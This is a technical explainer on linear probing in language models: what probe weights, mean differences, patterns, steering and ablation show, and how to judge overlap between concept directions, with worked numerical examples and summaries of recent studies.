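# Does linear decodability of a concept imply shared directions in a model's representations?

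## What are probes, concept directions, steering and ablation?

Linear probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds at some stage of its computation. A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them step by step to predict the next word. A researcher records those vectors, labels the texts that produced them (French or English, harmful request or harmless) and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors. If the classifier does better than chance on texts it wasn't trained on, the concept is linearly decodable.

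A probe measures how well a classifier can predict a concept from a model's representations. It does not measure whether the classifier has found the direction the model itself uses for the concept, or whether two decodable concepts that affect each other must share directions. Researchers often draw both of these geometric conclusions from decodability alone.

### Activations, positions and attention

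A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position its own vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation, written h below, is this vector at one layer and one token position. It has d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

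The individual numbers in h have no special role. Rotating the whole residual stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues point out. After the rotation, the 812th number would mix many of the old ones. This is why people look for concepts in directions rather than in single coordinates. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) measures how far the activation h extends along it.

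Most of a transformer's machinery works on each position separately. The exception is attention. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, states the point without qualification for standard transformers: attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. (Hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with so-called state-space layers, have a further route.) An attention layer consists of several heads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

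output at i = Σ a_ij M h_j, summed over all j ≤ i

The weights a_ij are positive, add up to one, and determine where the head takes information from. The matrix M is the same for every text and determines which part of each vector the head copies and what form the copy takes.

Suppose a user begins a conversation with "I'm a nurse on a night ward" and, a few sentences later, asks what dose of a common sedative is lethal. The activation at the word "nurse" cannot contain anything about the sedative, because the question comes later. The activation at the last token of the question can represent both the request and the user's job, provided an attention head has copied information about the job from the earlier tokens. The claim that "the model represents the user's profession" is therefore definite only if it specifies a layer and a position.

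### Reading a concept from an activation

A linear probe computes a score from an activation,

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of d weights and b is a single number that sets the threshold. A positive score means "concept present". The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and adjusts the weights until the probe gives the correct labels of the training examples as much probability as it can. The model stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image networks, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine whose running they do not disturb. They also noted that this kind of training is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

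The activations with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction. The score depends only on an activation's position along this direction, so two activations with the same position along it get the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

Although a probe is a simple classifier, it's important to test it on held-out examples, ones it did not train on, because it can fit even random labels when activations have many dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points into two groups in any way, unless the points are specially arranged. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe can therefore fit 4,097 examples perfectly even if someone assigned the labels by coin toss, so we can't learn anything about the model from perfect accuracy on a training set of that size.

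A common summary of held-out performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if three harmful requests score 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.4 and −1.2, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The threshold b doesn't affect the AUROC, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

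An even simpler way to get a direction, which needs no training, is to take the average activation on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. The result is called the mean difference. It need not be parallel to the weights of a probe trained on the same examples, because those weights also depend on how the activations scatter around the two averages. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. The direction is named after a behaviour, refusing, although the examples used to construct it differ in harmfulness.

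Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long menu of directions while using only a few at a time. For each activation it computes a list of numbers, one per feature,

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)

where E is a matrix, c and e are constant vectors and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds h as approximately D f + c, with a second matrix D. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of f, which drives most of its entries to zero. The menu is longer than the activation itself: for a model that takes both images and text, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained SAEs with about 32,000 features, eight per dimension. Only afterwards does a person, or another language model, look at the inputs on which a feature is active and give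 it a name. Each feature comes with two vectors, a row of E that reads it from the activation and a column of D that writes it back, and nothing in this training forces the two to be parallel.

### Changing an activation

Probes leave the model alone. Two other operations edit the activation while the model runs, so that researchers can see what happens to the output. Steering adds a direction,

h → h + a v

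where a sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h → h − (v·h) v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then v·h = 2. Steering with a = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along v is 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation subtracts an amount that depends on the activation and leaves every activation with a zero component along v. Ablating a subspace of several dimensions means removing the component along each of a set of mutually perpendicular directions that span it.

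Steering and ablation can each be done in several ways. To steer, for example, Rajaram and colleagues subtracted the average activation for one class of images from the average for another, then added the difference at every position that held part of an image, at a single layer. If v is ablated at only one layer, later layers can add a component along v again, because the residual stream is a running sum. The ablation Ferrando and colleagues describe for the refusal direction therefore removes v from the output of every component of the model.

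If v is the unit vector along a probe's weight vector w, steering by adding a·v to an activation raises that probe's score by a times the length of w. This follows from arithmetic and holds even if v has no effect on the model's later layers, so the increase doesn't show that the model uses v. The informative measurement is the effect on the text the model then produces.

### Three meanings of "linear representation"

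Much of this work appeals to the linear representation hypothesis, in its loose form the idea that models represent concepts as directions. The phrase has spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Its meaning is less settled. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

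- Subspace: a concept corresponds to a direction. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" lies along the same line as "woman" minus "man", and so do all similar pairs.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept. A weighted sum of the activation gives the probability that the output will be in French.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept, say from English to French, and leaves other concepts as they were.

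These claims are separate, as a few invented examples show. Suppose two coordinates of an activation both equal +1 on French text and −1 on English text, and the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first coordinate then identifies the language without error, but steering along that coordinate doesn't change the output. Conversely, a later layer may respond strongly to a direction along which ordinary texts hardly differ, so that steering works but a probe would be useless. Measurement also doesn't require the subspace sense. Suppose the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 3), the step from "man" to "woman" is (1, −3), and the first coordinate is zero for both male words. The two steps lie on different lines, but the first coordinate alone separates the female words from the male ones.

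At one place in the model the three senses do come together. After the last layer, the model scores each candidate word by the dot product of the activation with an output vector u for that word. It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

Here the model itself computes a weighted sum, so by construction it uses the direction that reads the concept. Even so, Park and colleagues find that clean steering generally requires a different vector. To change gender without changing language, the steering vector must be perpendicular to the reading direction for language, but the reading direction for gender need not be. They prove that the steering and reading directions coincide only under the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular by definition.

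Lee and colleagues object that this result covers only the last layer, while most probing looks at middle layers, where no such formula relates the activation to the output. They distinguish claims about formation, that a concept has become decodable at some point in the model, from claims about use, that later computation depends on the concept there. They add that testing either kind of claim requires specifying the model, location, concept and set of examples. This standard seems right, and it is stricter than the one applied in much of the literature.

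### The question of use and the question of sharing

In the nurse example, let A be the concept that the user works in health care and B the concept that the request is harmful. Suppose probes with directions w_A and w_B reliably decode both concepts from the activation at the last token of the question about the sedative.

For a single concept A, we can ask whether the direction that reads A, w_A, is the one the model uses for A. If the reply is more clinical because the user is a nurse, some later computation must respond to the user's job. It may respond along w_A, along another direction that rises and falls with w_A in the examples at hand, or along several directions at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, uses the word "feature" only for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects it, and cautions that there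 may be many such structures for the same concept. A successful steering experiment therefore supports the claim that the steered direction is one the model uses for A. The claim that it is the only one is stronger, and needs evidence that nothing else in the activation has the same effect.

The question is whether two concepts, A and B, share directions if both are decodable or if one influences the other. Suppose the model answers the nurse but refuses the same question from someone who gives no profession. The user's identity (A) has then changed how the model handles a request that looks harmful (B), but w_A and w_B need not overlap. If both directions have length one, adding a·w_A changes the component along w_B by a(w_A·w_B), which is zero if the two are perpendicular. A later layer can still take both components as input and let one alter the effect of the other. Researchers also speak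 of a shared direction when a single concept can be decoded along the same direction in different contexts, such as harmfulness in English and French requests. In either case, the evidence comes from comparing directions, for instance by the angle between them, or from testing a probe on data it was not built for.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. The model could use neither w_A nor w_B even if they are almost parallel, and it could use both even if they are perpendicular.

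## What does successful linear decoding prove?

If a linear probe works on held-out examples, the average activation with the concept differs from the average without it. This doesn't mean that the probe's weights point along that difference, and in practice they usually don't.

### The class averages differ

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that under any convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor if and only if the mean difference m = μ₁ − μ₀ is zero. Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. A constant predictor gives every example the same score, so at best it reflects how common the concept is.

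A loss is a penalty that depends on the score and the correct label. It is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Logistic loss and squared error are both convex.

One half of the proof replaces every activation with the average of its class. A convex function's average value is at least its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality), so when the loss is convex, this replacement cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the two class averages are equal, the replacement moves all activations to a single point, so the predictor gives them all the same score and does no better than a constant predictor. The predictor's loss on the original activations was at least as high, so it did no better than a constant there either.

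For the other half, take logistic regression and start from the best constant predictor, with w = 0. If π is the share of examples with the concept, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)m at this point. Unless m is zero, a small step along m lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant. Gradient descent from this point therefore takes its first step exactly along the mean difference m, and only later steps change the direction of w.

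The restriction to convex losses matters because researchers usually report accuracy or AUROC, and neither is a convex loss. Suppose that along some coordinate every example of class A sits at 0, while examples of class B sit at −1 with probability 2/3 and at +2 with probability 1/3. Both classes average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 still correctly classifies all of class A and two thirds of class B. The balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is then 5/6, or 83%.

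He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. But they note that a logistic probe fitted to optimality on such data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. To decode a concept linearly despite equal means, someone would have to pick the weights and threshold by hand or train directly for accuracy. If a probe trained in the usual way on plenty of data succeeds, the class means differ.

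A concept can be present in a model's representations even if linear decoding fails. For example, two coordinates might rise and fall together in one class and move in opposite directions in the other. Each coordinate can then have the same average in both classes, even though the product of the coordinates separates the classes well. Fel, Kowal and colleagues found such cases in an image model (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). After they removed a concept's linear trace, a quadratic classifier could still recover the concept from the covariances. Class averages can also be equal over a whole dataset but differ within each context.

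A difference between averages is a fairly modest finding. If a probe detects the user's profession at the last token of the question about the sedative, the average activation at that token differs between the nurses and the other users in the dataset. The stated profession may cause this difference, but so may anything else that distinguishes the two groups' messages, such as medical vocabulary.

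### Why the weights point elsewhere

A probe's weights also depend on the scatter around the class averages. Suppose two coordinates are normally distributed within each class, with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The concept raises the average of the first coordinate by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so m = (1, 0). The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. But the best linear probe has weights w proportional to (1, −0.9), which gives the second coordinate nearly as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign.

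The second coordinate is useful for cancelling noise in the first. We can think of the first coordinate as the concept plus some background, such as the topic of the text, and the second as mostly background. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the background variation without changing the gap between the class averages.

| Weights | Angle from the mean difference | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
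|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.45) | 24° | 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| (1, −0.9) | 42° | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The general formula takes one step of calculus. Let C be the within-class covariance matrix, which lists how much each pair of coordinates varies together among examples of the same class. Along the weights w, the gap between the class averages is w·m and the variance within a class is w·Cw. A good probe makes the squared gap large relative to this variance, so we look for the w that maximises

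(w·m)² / (w·Cw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Cw must be a multiple of m. The length of w doesn't matter here, so we can take

w = C⁻¹m

Statisticians call this Fisher's linear discriminant. In the example, C has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its inverse is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), and multiplying that matrix by (1, 0) gives the direction (1, −0.9). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. The discriminant is parallel to the mean difference m only when m lies along a principal axis of the scatter, for instance when the scatter is equal in all directions.

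Neuroscientists ran into this problem before people probed language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) objected to treating a classifier's large weights as a map of where the brain processes something. A surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. They distinguish a filter, the weights that combine measurements to extract a signal, from a pattern, which specifies how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In one of their examples, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), recovers the brain signal perfectly, although the second channel contains none of it. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice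 the weight of the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from the filter to the pattern. Let T be the covariance matrix of all activations, with both classes pooled. For a probe with weights w and score s, the pattern is

a = Tw / (variance of s)

Each entry of the pattern a is the slope from regressing one activation coordinate on the probe's score, or the average change in that coordinate when the score rises by one. This pattern is provably unique if the part of the activations it leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the score.

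For the discriminant, the pattern is always parallel to the mean difference, as Sadeghi and Becker show. The pooled covariance T equals C plus the spread between the two class averages, so

Tw = Cw + π(1 − π)(m·w)m

and since Cw = m, both terms are multiples of m. In the two-dimensional example with equally common classes, Tw is (0.44, 0). The probe has a large weight on the second coordinate, and its pattern correctly has a zero there.

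"The direction of the concept" can therefore refer to two different vectors. The filter detects the concept better, often by a wide margin. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three current models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detector had a held-out AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 in every case, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The pattern better describes how activations with and without the concept differ. Neither calculation involves the model's later layers, so we can't tell from them what steering along either vector or ablating it would do.

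### Many directions fit the same examples

The formula w = C⁻¹m requires C to have an inverse. With fewer examples than dimensions, C has none, and the training data no longer determine the weights. A probe can then fit almost any labelling, and can do so with many different sets of weights.

For example, suppose a probe with weight vector w is trained on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. At least 3,096 mutually perpendicular directions are also perpendicular to all 1,000 activations, and adding any combination of them to w leaves every training score unchanged. If w has length 1 and is a combination of the training activations, adding a vector of length 3 from this unused space produces a weight vector whose cosine similarity to w is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The two probes still give identical scores on every training example. New activations generally extend into the unused space,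 so held-out tests can rule out some weight vectors, but they don't narrow the acceptable ones to a single vector.

In practice, regularisation makes the choice. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w to the loss, to keep the probe from fitting noise. The corresponding change to the discriminant is

w = (C + λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. As λ grows, the result approaches the mean difference, and if C has an inverse, the result approaches the discriminant as λ shrinks to zero. With λ = 1, the two-dimensional example gives the weights (1, −0.45) in the table, 24 degrees from the mean difference.

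Logistic regression behaves similarly. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the slope of the loss points along m. As the penalty vanishes on separable data, the weights tend towards the maximum-margin direction, the one with the widest gap between the two classes. Rescaling the coordinates before training, a routine step, also changes how strongly the penalty shrinks each weight. Two groups could therefore probe the same activations with different settings and report noticeably different directions for the same concept, both with excellent accuracy.

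A high score wouldn't show which of them was right, because performance changes little near its maximum. In the two-dimensional example, all weights between (1, −0.7) and (1, −1.1) have an AUROC of about 0.93 or more, even though the ends of that range are 13 degrees apart. With thousands of dimensions, there are many more ways for directions to differ and still score about the same.

Models can also make the same information available along many directions at once. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment on the older language model BERT, in which a procedure trains classifiers for parts of speech, removes the directions they use, and trains new classifiers on what is left. After 20 rounds, the procedure had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. The average representations of the 18 categories can differ along at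 most 17 dimensions, so a probe may be able to succeed along far more directions than the averages differ along.

More data would fix some of this, but not the effect of correlated attributes. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a dataset ask about drugs and only 20% of the other users do. Among requests of the same kind, being a nurse shifts the average activation by (1, 0), and asking about drugs shifts it by (0, 2) whoever is asking. The mean difference between nurses and others is then

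(1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2)(0, 2) = (1, 1.2)

This direction is 50 degrees from the shift that profession produces, and training on a million examples would not change the angle. He et al. describe the same mixture for image attributes. When two attributes are associated in the data, the direction for one contains a component that belongs to the other.

Here the trained probe can be closer to the profession's own shift than the mean difference is. Drug questions also add variance within each group along the second coordinate, and the discriminant gives less weight to coordinates with high within-group variance. If all other within-group variance is 0.1 in each coordinate, the discriminant is 9 degrees from (1, 0). If it is 1, the discriminant is 36 degrees away. So although the mean difference accurately summarizes the dataset, it doesn't necessarily isolate the direction of the labeled concept.

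### Control tasks

Such correlations often come from the surface of the text. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a part-of-speech probe may simply associate the word "walk" with the label "verb", without using the word's role in the sentence. Similarly, a probe for whether the writer is a health-care worker might rely on the word "nurse", and would then give a false positive on "my sister is a nurse".

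Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

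On ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, a linear probe predicted the real tags with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. This result is still a standard argument for linear probes, though their 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that they also memorise a good deal.

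Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there without showing that the layer represents grammar better.

Later work questioned the reasoning behind control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By the usual measure, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing relevant to random labels, so any success on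 the control task must come from the probe. That assumption is doubtful because a random tag depends only on the word's identity, which representations do encode. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes only that, when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has used the property of interest or a spurious one.

A good control task matches the most likely shortcut in the data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that reason step by step before they answer. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe predicted the label with an average AUROC of 0.84 over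 25 tasks in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The likely shortcut here was position, because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained one set of control probes on labels drawn at random for each position, and another on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In LLaMA, these probes averaged 0.62 and 0.55, respectively. Position therefore explains some of the real probes' success, but not most of it.

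Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. Even a perfect control result would not determine the geometry of the representations, because probes with very different weights can have the same selectivity.

### Weights and patterns in 150 probes

Mehrafarin and Konstas also used their probes to measure how far filters and patterns diverge in language models. They had 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. For each probe, they computed the weight vector, its pattern using Haufe and colleagues' formula, and the mean difference between recovering and failed activations.

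| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five trainings | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mean difference, least similar pair of five trainings | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agreement between pattern and mean difference is roughly what the algebra predicts for a well-fitted probe, so it mainly confirms that the theory applies. The angle between weights and pattern is more informative because no theorem fixes its size. Cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees, much wider than the 42 degrees in the two-dimensional example. These probes detect the difference between the two kinds of activation well, but their weights point far from the direction along which the activations differ.

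The lower two rows show stability. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the least similar pair among the five versions. Although any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, the least similar weight vectors were typically 33 to 35 degrees apart, compared with about 8 degrees for the mean differences. Most tasks supplied 250 questions with a hundred or more labelled activations each, so a shortage of activations can't be the whole explanation. But activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble one another, so the effective amount of data may have been much smaller than the number of activations.

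These labels concern reasoning, and the gap could be smaller or larger for probes of a user's identity or a request's harmfulness. But the gap appears wherever activations scatter unevenly around their averages, and so does the instability of the weights. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built the directions for their interventions from class averages instead of probe weights.

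## How is overlap between directions computed, and what counts as high?

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a cosine of 0.30 between probe weights and patterns. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would practically never overlap that much, even though 0.30 looks low. Whether an overlap counts as high therefore depends on what it is compared with, and random directions, the usual choice, are often the wrong one.

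### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two directions is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. The sign matters for steering, because at −1 a push along one direction undoes an equal push along the other. It doesn't matter for ablation, which removes the component along a direction whether that component is positive or negative.

To find the chance level, we fix u and draw v at random from all directions in d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinates so that u is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to one and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine averages zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

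A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero on this scale, so it is very unlikely to come from two random directions. It's still small in practice: steering by one unit along u shifts the activation by only 0.1 along v, and only 1% of v's squared length lies along u. "High" can mean either "unlikely by chance" or "large enough to matter", and in thousands of dimensions the second requires a much larger cosine than the first.

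### Subspace overlap

A concept may take up several directions, in which case we have to compare subspaces. Let B₁ and B₂ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, k columns in one and k′ in the other. The matrix B₁ᵀB₂ contains the dot product of every column of B₁ with every column of B₂. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the cosines of the principal angles. The first is the largest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the largest still available among directions perpendicular to those already picked. The subspace overlap is the average of their squares,

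overlap = (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / m

where m is the smaller of k and k′. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. For random subspaces, each of the k·k′ dot products has an average square of 1/d, so the expected overlap is max(k, k′)/d. That is 0.0005 for two planes in 4,096 dimensions, but 0.024 for a plane and a 100-dimensional subspace.

Two pairs of subspaces can have the same average overlap even if only one pair shares a direction. For example, in a four-dimensional space, the plane spanned by axes 1 and 2 shares one direction with the plane spanned by axes 1 and 3. The squared cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0, so the overlap is 0.5. The plane spanned by axes 1 and 2 shares no direction with the plane spanned by (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), but both squared cosines are 0.5, so the overlap is also 0.5. The individual principal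 angles distinguish the two cases.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used this measure to compare five categories of request that models tend to refuse, such as scams and copyright violations, with 100 requests in each. They presented each request twice, once with an instruction to be maximally helpful and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one last-token activation from the other. They centred these differences and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, to get a plane for each category.

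In Llama-3-8B, the average overlap between two categories was 0.83. Part of this could come from the decision to refuse or comply, which all five categories share. So Sharma and colleagues removed the two principal components of the pooled differences that correlated best with the model's preference for the word REFUSE over COMPLY, then fitted the planes again. The overlap fell to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, and was 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B after the same step. Random planes overlapped by 0.0005 or 0.0006, as the formula predicts.

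These overlaps are hundreds of times the chance level, but comparison with random planes only tests whether the categories are unrelated, which is easy to rule out. PCA picks the directions of greatest variance, and five sets of differences that come from the same two instructions in the same model may well vary most along the same directions, whatever the requests are about. A more demanding test would shuffle the requests among the categories before fitting the planes, to see whether the categories are distinguishable. If the shuffled sets overlapped no more than the real ones, the measure would show no difference between the categories.

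Sharma and colleagues also tested whether overlap predicts side effects. They ablated the plane of one category (the version from before the removal step) and measured how much the preference for REFUSE changed on requests from another. When they removed two decision components, the correlation between overlap and the size of this change, across pairs of categories and layers, was 0.43 in Llama, 0.21 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma. When they removed four, the correlations were 0.02, −0.04 and 0.10. They give the strong correlation at two components as one reason for choosing two, so the figures for that setting probably overstate how well overlap predicts side effects. They also often found that ablating category A's plane affected category B more than ablating B's affected A. Overlap can't explain this difference, because the overlap of A with B equals that of B with A.

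### Overlap between SAE features

With sparse autoencoders, each concept comes with a short list of features, and we can compare the lists. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, did this for safety and language in three models and eight languages. For each layer they selected the five features whose activity was most informative about whether the model's response would be harmful, and likewise five for the language of the prompt. The Jaccard overlap of two lists A and B is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

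J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two five-feature lists can only be 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1. If an SAE has 32,000 features, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of random lists share a feature, so any value above zero is unlikely to arise by chance. A value of zero is much less informative, because an SAE can have two features with nearly parallel directions, and each list may include a different one.

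Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore also compared the directions themselves. They took the decoder vector of each feature, the one it writes into the activation, found the largest cosine between each vector in A and any vector in B, and averaged these maxima over A:

DecCos(A, B) = average over i in A of max over j in B of cos(d_i, d_j)

Taking the maximum inflates this measure. A single random cosine averages zero, but the largest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.018 in 4,096 dimensions. The largest of 50 averages 0.035, and the largest across a whole dictionary of 32,000 features averages about 0.065. So values for sets of different sizes aren't comparable, and swapping A and B can change the result.

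Upadhyaya and Sikdar give the safety features for English and Hindi as an example of low similarity, with a Jaccard overlap of zero and a decoder cosine of 0.021. This is close to what five random directions would give. They use z-scores to decide which values are high. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the mean of its own model's values. It can be used to identify which language pairs are more similar than others in the same model, but not whether any pair is more similar than chance, since half of a set of random values would also be above their median.

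### Probe transfer

Cosines compare directions without reference to what they do on data. Probe transfer is a functional alternative: train a probe in one context, then test it in another without retraining. If scores in the second context are normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, the result is

AUROC = Φ( w₁·m₂ / √(2 w₁·C₂w₁) )

Here w₁ is the probe from the first context, m₂ and C₂ are the mean difference and within-class covariance in the second, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula does not include w₂, the second context's own probe. Transfer only requires that the second context's mean difference along w₁ be large enough relative to the noise along w₁.

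Two probes can therefore be almost perpendicular and still transfer between contexts. Suppose the concept shifts activations by (3, 3) in both contexts, but the within-class variances of the two coordinates are 0.1 and 1 in the first context and 1 and 0.1 in the second. The best probes are proportional to (10, 1) and (1, 10), with a cosine of 0.20, yet the first probe has an AUROC of 0.99 in the second context. Probes with similar directions can also perform differently. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, the weights (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) have a cosine of 0.74, but one has an AUROC of 0.76 and the other 0.95.

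An AUROC below the chance level of 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so a probe may rank the requests in a new language perfectly and still label every one of them harmful, if activations in that language are shifted along w₁. Good transfer also doesn't show that the probe detects the intended concept in both datasets. A probe meant to detect nurses may instead detect medical vocabulary, and it will still transfer between any two datasets in which only the nurses use that vocabulary.

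### Activations fill few dimensions

The chance level of 1/√d assumes that all directions are equally likely. Directions computed from activations aren't like that, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. Suppose we assign labels to examples by coin toss and compute the mean difference. The result is pure noise, but it's noise with the same covariance as the activations, so it tends to lie along their directions of greatest variance. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal axes, the typical squared cosine between two such vectors is about

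(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² = 1 / (effective dimension)

If 50 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective dimension is 50, and the cosines between random mean differences are about ±0.14 instead of ±0.016.

| Measure | Chance level, 4,096 equal dimensions | Chance level, effective dimension 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine (standard deviation) | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Overlap of two planes (average) | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
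| Nearest-neighbour cosine, five directions each (average) | 0.018 | 0.16 |

The effective dimension can be far below 50. In one of the Llama models that Sharma and colleagues tested, two principal components accounted for over 60% of the variance in the pooled differences. Even if the two contributed equally, the effective dimension would be at most 1/(0.3² + 0.3²), or 5.6. Vectors drawn at random from this distribution would typically have cosines of around 0.4. The researchers chose the random planes in their control experiment without accounting for this concentration of variance. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length, so it isn't surprising that ablating a fitted plane had 147 to 319 times as much effect as ablating a random one.

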